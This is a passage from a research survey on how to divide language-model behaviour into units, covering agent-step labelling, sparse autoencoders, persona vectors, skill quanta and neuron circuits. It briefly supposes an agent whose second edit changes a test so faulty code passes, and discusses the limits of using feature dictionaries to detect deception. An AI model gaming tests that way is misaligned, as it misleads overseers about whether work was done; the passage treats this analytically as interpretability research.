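An agent's steps have clearer boundaries. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, a step ends when the model's output does, so a program can find where each one begins and ends. But a single step can include planning, a search and a comment on the previous result.

The study therefore allows several labels per step. It takes them from the taxonomy in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has ten main groups, such as planning, reasoning and executing, divided into 46 narrower actions. A language model reads each step, with the eight before it as context, picks out up to three short quotations that each show a distinct move, and assigns each quotation a group and a narrower action. It labelled 947,383 steps from 27,803 runs by 80 models, with an average of 1.97 quotations per step.

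A list of labels leaves out how the units relate to one another, and *Structural analyses in the study of behavior* argues that researchers need to study those relations to understand behaviour as a whole. The agent study does this partly by measuring transitions:

transition(g → h) = P(next step contains h | this step contains g)

Suppose 40 steps contain evaluation, and 30 of the steps right after them contain planning. The transition from evaluation to planning is then 0.75. Ten groups have 100 such transitions, including those from a group to itself. The transitions from one group can add up to more than 1, because the next step may contain several groups.

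The study began with 318 measurements, 211 of the agents' actions and 107 of their language. It kept the 79 that were stable within a task, reasonably consistent across tasks and different enough between models. Of these, 31 concerned actions, and 14 of those concerned transitions.

It then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many measurements. Two dimensions, "planful" and "deliberate", explained 78% of the variation in the action measurements. A planful model writes what it will do next at almost every step, and a deliberate one spends much of each step analysing what it has just observed. The language measurements gave four more dimensions, which the study calls talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

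More planful models succeeded at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38), though this doesn't show that planning caused the success. Both action dimensions reappeared when the researchers left out each of the 12 kinds of task in turn, so neither dimension depends on any one kind of task.

It is less clear that the dimensions measure what their names suggest. On a sample of 56 steps, the model's labels agreed poorly with a human annotator's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model marked planning in 22 steps and the person marked it in 11. Two people who tested the taxonomy for Gao and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.87 on the main groups, but they were labelling 20 sentences from research papers about agents. A model can label thousands of runs consistently and still apply the label "planning"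 differently than a person would.

A high transition into a group may also show only that the group is common, rather than that it tends to follow a particular group. If a model plans in 80% of its steps, whatever came before, every transition into planning is about 0.8. To measure order separately, researchers could divide each transition by how often the second group occurs overall. The study made a similar correction for pairs of groups within a step, and none of those 45 corrected measurements passed its tests.

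Models also differ in how much they put into a step. Ten commands count as one step if a model runs them in a single output, but as ten if it runs them separately. In one example, GPT-5.1, which had the lowest planful score, planned at the start and then ran long batches of commands. The study adjusts for the task and for the software that runs the agent, but not for a model's tendency to do more in each step.

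### One agent log at three lengths

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and logs these actions: plan, search, search, edit, test, edit. The table describes the run in units of three lengths.

| Description | Units | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six actions | plan, search, search, edit, test, edit | What did the agent do after the test? Did it test its last edit? |
| Three phases | planning (plan), locating the fault (search, search), repair (edit, test, edit) | Did the agent look for the fault before changing the code? Which phase took most of the work? |
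| One strategy | find the fault, change the code, revise after a test | Does the agent approach other bugs this way? Does this work better than rewriting the file? |

Only the six actions show that the agent never tested its last edit. Their order matters as well as their number. The log "search, plan, search, edit, edit, test" contains exactly the same actions, but in that run the agent tests its final version. (The choice of unit also affects the rate, since the untested edit is one step in six but one run in one.)

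The phases are better for seeing where the work went, but counting actions can mislead. Suppose the agent wrote 300 tokens for the plan, 50 for each search, 900 for the first edit, 100 for the test and 600 for the second edit. Repair takes up half the actions but 80% of the tokens, while locating the fault takes up a third of the actions and 5% of the tokens. Tokens serve roughly the same purpose here as time does for Baum.

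The phases also depend on what the researcher chooses to group. The developers of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, grouped its commands into phases such as reproducing a bug, locating it and editing the code. When Gao and colleagues labelled 100 of its runs, they also found planning, evaluation and reflection, which the developers' phases did not include.

To find out whether "edit, test, edit" is one repair, a researcher could rerun the agent from just after the test, with the failing result changed to a passing one. If the agent still made the second edit, the test result probably wasn't the reason for it.

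The strategy is the right unit for comparing approaches across many bugs, but a single run contains only one instance of it. Training may assign reward over a different length from the unit the researcher uses to describe the run.

None of the three descriptions shows whether the agent fixed the program. Its second edit might have changed the test so that the faulty code would pass. The log entry would still be "edit", and a researcher who called the last phase "repair" without opening the file would be wrong.

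## Features inside the model

Every unit discussed so far is a stretch of output or a class of outputs, and researchers have had to decide where it begins and what belongs in it. If a network computes with definite units of its own, finding them might settle some of these decisions. For example, if one internal feature became active just before a model wrote either "I can't help with that" or the same sentence in Spanish, that would be a reason to count the two replies as one behaviour.

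A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't tell from its activation which of them is present. This makes neurons hard to treat as features, even though they are already separate parts of the network and their activations can be read off. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this view, each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little confusion when only a few features are active at once, but it means that each neuron takes part in many features.

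### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the language model's activations. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model for one token. The autoencoder computes an activation for each of its latents and then uses these to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the numbers in W and b. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of W_dec. The reconstruction, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. The directions together form the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than x has numbers.

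Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the latents' activations to zero, and it equals the sum of those activations times a weight, λ. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

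Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1 and the constant is zero. The dictionary has a latent for "blue" with direction (1, 0), one for "square" with direction (0, 1) and one for "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| "blue" at 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 3 | 16.3 |
| "blue" at 3, "square" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
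| "blue square" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows both rebuild x perfectly, but "blue square" does it with less total activation and so has the lower loss. The loss has no term for meaning or for what the language model will write next.

Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

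To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents are the network's natural units. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would yield such a set.

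"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The researchers moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching, and measured the reconstruction error.

Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for "blue", and a larger one has latents for "light blue", "dark blue" and the phrase "make sure". Adding "make sure" to the small dictionary supplies missing information, so the error falls. Adding "light blue" makes the small dictionary represent the same colour twice, so the error rises unless the researcher also removes "blue". Leask and colleagues call latents like "make sure" novel latents and those like "light blue" reconstruction latents.

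Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added to it, so they counted as novel. In a comparison of the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

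"Make sure" is an example of a novel latent. On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, and the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

Stitching proves that the smaller dictionary in each pair is incomplete, but a larger one might still be complete. There is no sign of this in GPT-2, where the largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest but still has about 42% as much error. Some of that remaining error may come from the sparsity penalty.

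Larger dictionaries also contain latents that split or combine those in smaller ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The table above shows latents combining. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes with two active at a time, but a dictionary with nine latents can represent each pairing of colour and shape with only one active.

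To look for latents that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

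This is good evidence that many latents share recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of its parts are odd, such as "Californian cities" for the Android operating system. Its training also favours sparse descriptions, so its latents may be combinations too. Even if a direction can be written as a sum of parts, the language model may not compute those parts separately.

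A researcher therefore controls how fine-grained the features are by choosing a dictionary size, much as the weight α controls how fine-grained the rules are in Holtzman and colleagues' criterion for a good rule.

### Latents with gaps

The penalty on activation can also keep a latent that otherwise looks easy to interpret from activating on some inputs where it should. For example, a "starts with S" latent should be active on the word "short". But if the dictionary also has a latent for "short", training can reduce total activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to that latent and leaving the general one inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

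In an initial experiment with invented data, an autoencoder with four latents recovered four features perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, more general feature, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active. When the researchers switched it off, the model's score for the correct first letter fell sharply, but there was no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

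Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They distinguish it from harmless splitting, as when one dictionary has separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L". A researcher can find both of those latents and add them together, but the gaps in an absorbed feature can be anywhere.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how often a latent fails to activate on texts similar to those that activate it, whatever the cause. They collect 15 texts that activate a latent, have a language model write ten more like them, and count how many of the new texts activate it. A latent that activates on eight of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.8.

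In a Gemma dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 latents scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Only 82 of these (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. But these counts exclude rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up most of the dictionary. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

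The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had annotators compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

A latent for "harmful requests" could therefore miss some harmful requests, just as a list of refusal phrases misses some refusals. A reader can see which wordings the list covers, but has to test the latent to find its gaps.

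### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If latents were natural units, training the same autoencoder again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

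In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run may therefore miss features that a researcher would find useful.

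The amount of disagreement between dictionaries depends on their design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in one GPT-2 dictionary had close counterparts in another of the same size. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between dictionaries of the older design, which penalises activation, than between TopK dictionaries.

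Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other runs contained a close match for each latent. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't comparable with the 42% for Pythia because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differed. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

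Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents.

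Even so, the unstable latents as a group covered much the same region of activation space in each run, though each run divided it differently, so they were not just noise. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, an individual latent is the wrong unit in that region, but the region itself may be a good one.

### Comparison with random directions

A high score on the standard tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

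Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training they had restricted. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

The second version did almost as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variance in one comparison, where full training explained 85%, and scored 0.88 for interpretability in another, where full training scored 0.90. It did at least as well as full training on a test of causal editing, in which researchers change one fact about a city, such as its country, and check that other facts stay the same.

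These directions are less random than they sound, however. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training the directions does help. With fully random directions, the explained variance fell to 58%, and the score for causal editing was 0.57 to 0.62 instead of 0.72 to 0.74.

Fully random directions matched trained ones in one test, which looks for a single latent that predicts a concept such as the sentiment of a review. Both scored 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will correlate with some of them by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

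### Which latents carry the most weight

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed a standard that doesn't require a unique dictionary. A researcher first chooses how finely to divide concepts, and a good dictionary then meets five criteria:

- no two latents stand for the same concept
- no concept is missing
- no latent mixes unrelated concepts
- no latent goes unused
- only a few latents are active on any input

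They argue that averaging over all latents equally is misleading, because a few latents account for much of the activation. In the typical dictionary, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input.

Zhang and Wang compared the dominant quarter of latents (those with the largest average share of activation) with the rest, across more than 600 autoencoders. Given only a description of a latent, a language model had to rank three texts by how strongly they activated it. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for dominant latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it. There is stronger evidence that dominant latents duplicate other latents. In the median dictionary, they had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

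### Useful without being unique

A dictionary of features can be useful even if another is equally good. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

This defence works well when a researcher can check the result directly. If switching off a latent removes an unwanted association from a classifier and leaves everything else intact, it doesn't matter that another dictionary would have split the association between two latents.

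The pragmatic defence of features works badly for claims that something is absent, because those claims need a complete dictionary and the defence gives up completeness. Some researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features would let them verify that the model would never lie. Finding no active latent for deception can't support that conclusion if the dictionary is incomplete, if its deception latent fails to activate on some cases of deception, or if training the dictionary with another seed would have produced such a latent.

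### Representing something and doing something

Researchers usually identify a latent by the inputs that activate it, but a behaviour is something the model outputs. Suppose a latent is active whenever a prompt asks for a forged document. It would be active for "Write me a fake doctor's note" whether the model then refused, wrote the note or produced a useless template. Its activation would therefore indicate what the model had detected in the request, but not how the model would respond.

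Two latents can also respond to different inputs but have similar effects on the output. Zhang and Wang describe a pair in a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the latents were active on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, and both were active on only seven. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations, both made the same chosen next token more likely, by similar amounts. The latents would count as two units if classified by their inputs, but as close to one if classified by this effect.

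To connect a direction with a behaviour, researchers have to change the model's activations along that direction and observe the output. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for character traits in *Persona Vectors*, mainly "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. Their method starts from a trait's name and a short description instead of a dictionary of features.

A language model first turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, a set of questions and a scoring guide for a judge. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the judge, another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep the answers that followed the instructions, average the model's activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract:

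v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

The result, v, is the persona vector. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. With a positive α, the "evil" vector made the model propose cruel or unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. This is much better evidence of a link to behaviour than a list of texts that activate a latent, because the researchers changed the activations along each direction and the outputs changed as a result.

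Steering could also reduce a trait that a model had picked up in fine-tuning, although strong steering made the model worse at general knowledge questions. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the change in the trait and did less damage. (Directions like these also appear in research on why narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour broadly.)

Researchers still had to define the trait first. The judge's scoring guide determined both which answers went into each average and whether steering had worked. If one guide counts only flattery as sycophancy and another also counts agreeing with a user's mistakes, they can produce different vectors, and each vector may score well under its own guide.

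Suppose a researcher wants a vector for refusal, and the judge identifies refusals by the opening "I can't". The judge would count reply D to the request for a doctor's note as a refusal, although that reply supplies the note. Steering with the resulting vector might just produce more sentences that begin with "I can't", and the judge would score that as a success.

Once a researcher has a vector, though, it can help them test the definition behind it. If steering with a vector built only from English refusals also produces more refusals in Spanish, without producing more replies like D, that is evidence that the refusals share something besides their wording.

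## Neuron groups and circuits

A persona vector lets researchers change a behaviour, but it doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce it. Some researchers look for those parts directly, and treat each part that carries out one computation as a unit. On this view, two outputs are instances of the same behaviour if the same mechanism produced them. For example, "an apple" and "an essential role" would count as the same behaviour if one mechanism makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Two occurrences of the same word would count as different behaviours if different mechanisms produced them.

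### Skills learned in discrete pieces

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as models grow, while some abilities appear suddenly.

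Their answer is that the smooth curve averages over many small jumps. They rank the quanta by how often each one helps to predict text, and assume that the share of tokens that need the k-th quantum is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. The model learns the most useful quanta first. If a missing quantum costs the same amount of loss wherever the model needs it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of about

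L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

L_∞ is the loss that would remain if the model learned every quantum. With α equal to 1, doubling the number of quanta learned halves the avoidable loss. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large can hold twice as many. The amount of data needed grows faster than the number of quanta, because rarer quanta appear in fewer examples. With α equal to 1, a model needs four times as much data to learn twice as many quanta.

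Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Its loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real text. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on a single token occasionally dropped at one model size, but it usually fell at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. They concede that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation than most tokens depending on many hidden jumps.

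To find the quanta, they computed the gradient of the loss for each token separately. If the model uses the same part of the network to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and sorted them into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for one recognisable reason. One cluster contained many different tokens, each the next number in a sequence.

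Similar gradients are a meaningful basis for a unit, because a small training step on one token will also reduce the loss on another token with a similar gradient. But the method puts each token in exactly one cluster, although most tokens seem to be polygenic, and the researchers chose the number of clusters. The theory also predicts how quickly cluster sizes fall from largest to smallest. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

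### What became of the quanta

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) later supported the idea of hidden jumps. It split the change in each token's loss into parts, one for each of a set of directions in which training moved the parameters. It then clustered the tokens separately for each direction, so one token could belong to several clusters.

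One test of this method used a model learning to add three-digit numbers. In 247 + 138 = 385, the 8 depends on both the tens column and a carried 1. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of the digit, while clustering by the separate parts of the loss also recovered carrying. The method solves much of the problem of polygenic tokens, but it assumes that each skill lies along a direction that stays fixed during training.

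The original assumption that quanta are independent has held up less well. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to judge whether 16 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each covering four of those bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task within 2 billion examples, compared with none of 40 trained on the full task alone. How soon a model learns a skill can therefore depend heavily on what else it has learned, as well as on how often it needs the skill.

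Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put both influences into one formula:

time to learn q ∝ κ_q / p_q

p_q is the share of examples that need quantum q, and κ_q is how hard q is to learn given the quanta the model already has. For example, a network learns to compute x⁸ more easily if it can already square a number.

Their experiments suggest that the quanta can depend on the data. In an artificial task, the answers to some questions could be worked out from the answers to simpler ones. When the simpler and harder questions were about equally common, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the harder questions were five times as common, networks mostly learned those first, apparently by a shortcut that didn't use the simpler answers. The target functions were the same in both cases, but the networks seem to have split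 the task into different parts.

Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate quanta, or 22 at a finer setting, from a small transformer that learned to write numbers in English words. They have not tried the method on a large language model or shown that the same units would reappear in another training run.

The quanta were meant to explain smooth scaling curves, but these curves are weak evidence for them because other theories predict similar ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that the original model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training continues. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives part of the curve from interference between features and another part from layers averaging out one another's errors. Neither mechanism requires discrete skills.

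Even if a model learns skills one at a time, it may not store them in separate places. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), networks can learn skills in distinct stages because common skills develop so much faster than rare ones, even when the skills aren't separated internally. In their 2025 paper, Michaud and colleagues tried to remove the neurons for one task from a small network while keeping another task intact. The two tasks often used some of the same neurons, and how much they shared depended on the random seed. Extra training with a penalty that favours using fewer neurons then separated them.

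### Neurons as the parts of a circuit

Researchers who trace circuits have mostly used sparse autoencoder latents, rather than neurons, as the components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier comparisons of the two were biased against neurons.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the activations of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's importance, and together these changes closed the gap with sparse autoencoders.

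Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". To test a circuit, they kept its neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activation:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

The quantity m is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured before the model converts its scores into probabilities. For example, if m is 5 for the whole model, 1 when every neuron is at its average and 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The reverse test disables the circuit and checks that little of the preference survives. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests.

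The evidence comes from four sets of sentences built on fixed templates. It doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis, since a neuron can matter for verb agreement and also respond to unrelated things. But neurons have a practical advantage over latents because they don't depend on which autoencoder a researcher trained.

In a case study, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

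These interventions are good evidence that the neurons affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the six groups are the network's own units, because people chose the 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into groups that matched an earlier study of another model.

### Finding groups without naming a behaviour

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues first look for groups of neurons that a model repeatedly uses together, then investigate what each group does. They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, using 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to bring out particular behaviours.

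The first step is attribution, which estimates how much each neuron influenced the model's most probable next token, ŷ:

score = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the second factor is how fast the log-probability of ŷ changes as h changes. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3 scores 0.6. A neuron with a higher activation of 5 but a rate of 0.01 scores only 0.05. For each prompt, the researchers keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers.

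Next they build a graph in which each neuron is a point, and link two neurons if they appear together in these lists more often than chance predicts. If two neurons each appear for 1,000 of 10 million prompts, chance predicts 0.1 joint appearances, so even five would be remarkable. If each appears for a million prompts, chance predicts 100,000.

An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many strong links to one another. A setting called the resolution controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six resolutions and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that were important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

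Neurons can appear together without working together, so in the last step the researchers switch off neurons on new prompts. They then measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original next-token distribution and the new one.

| Test | Neurons switched off in the chosen layers | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | Divergence of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-active neurons | Divergence of at most 0.2 |
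| Layer necessity | All except the always-active neurons | Divergence of at least 0.7 |

Without the layer test, keeping any few neurons would look sufficient in layers whose neurons have no effect on the prediction. The researchers say a community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers.

### The word after "an"

One community affects which word the model predicts after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Switching off the community changed the top prediction to "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

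The community has six neurons in six different layers. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the community seemed to be involved. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and four always-active ones out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The rest of the network, including all attention components and the neurons in other layers, was still working, so the six neurons don't produce the word by themselves.

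Switching off everything in the six layers except the always-active neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than switching off the six neurons alone. Since removing more neurons can change the prediction less, the divergence is a poor measure of how much a group contributes. Perhaps some of the other neurons push towards words like "crucial" and distort the prediction more when nothing counteracts them.

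Shilov and colleagues then tried every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, switching off all other neurons in those layers except the always-active ones. In the table, N14 is the most influential neuron and N5 is one of its partners, each named after its layer.

| Members of the community kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| N14 and N5 | 0.07 |
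| The four others, without N14 and N5 | 0.65 |
| N14 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Someone who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The researchers call this arrangement redundant voting, in which the neurons push in the same direction and can partly substitute for one another. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

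### How much the groups explain

The communities explained 10.3% of new prompts in at least one layer, 8.7% in at least four layers and 3.3% in at least twelve. These explanations are partial, because a community that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's neurons contribute.

Some of this coverage could be luck, since the researchers test each community on many combinations of its layers and it needs to pass on only one. To check this, they used a million prompts to find communities in a separate run, then shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffling preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. The first 10,000 shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Even so, a group can pass these tests on a particular prompt without being much of a unit.

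A language model then classified the communities found at one resolution. The last column gives shares of the prompts that at least one classified community explained.

| Type of behaviour | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
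| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

More than three-fifths of the communities complete a stock phrase or suppress a token. One lowers the probability of "fraction". Few communities handle grammar, but they account for many prompts because a mechanism for agreement is useful in much text. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

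### Dependence on settings and data

The best single resolution explained 5.74% of prompts, the best pair 8.13%, and all six together 10.28%. Each resolution therefore yields groups that the others do not. Within one resolution a neuron can belong to only one community, so the method may split up neurons that work together or assign a shared neuron to just one of its groups. Pooling the resolutions helps, but it also makes the total number of communities depend on the researchers' settings.

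Changing the prompts used to build the graph changes the communities. Common behaviours are easier to find, and a behaviour that rarely occurs in Wikipedia or mathematical text may not show up in the graph. Failing to find a community for a behaviour is therefore not evidence against a small group of neurons producing it.

The method also examines only the last token of each prompt. In "2 + 5 =", some relevant neurons may act at the "2" and the "5", and the method can't connect them with those that act at the equals sign.

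### Mechanisms and behaviours don't match one to one

One mechanism can serve several behaviours. A community that supports multiplication also takes part in finding prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others on 28 neurons that the same model uses both to add numbers and to answer questions about hours, weekdays and months. If behaviours are grouped by the neurons they share, "5 + 4" and "What month comes four months after May?" are at least partly the same skill, though a teacher would probably treat them as different.

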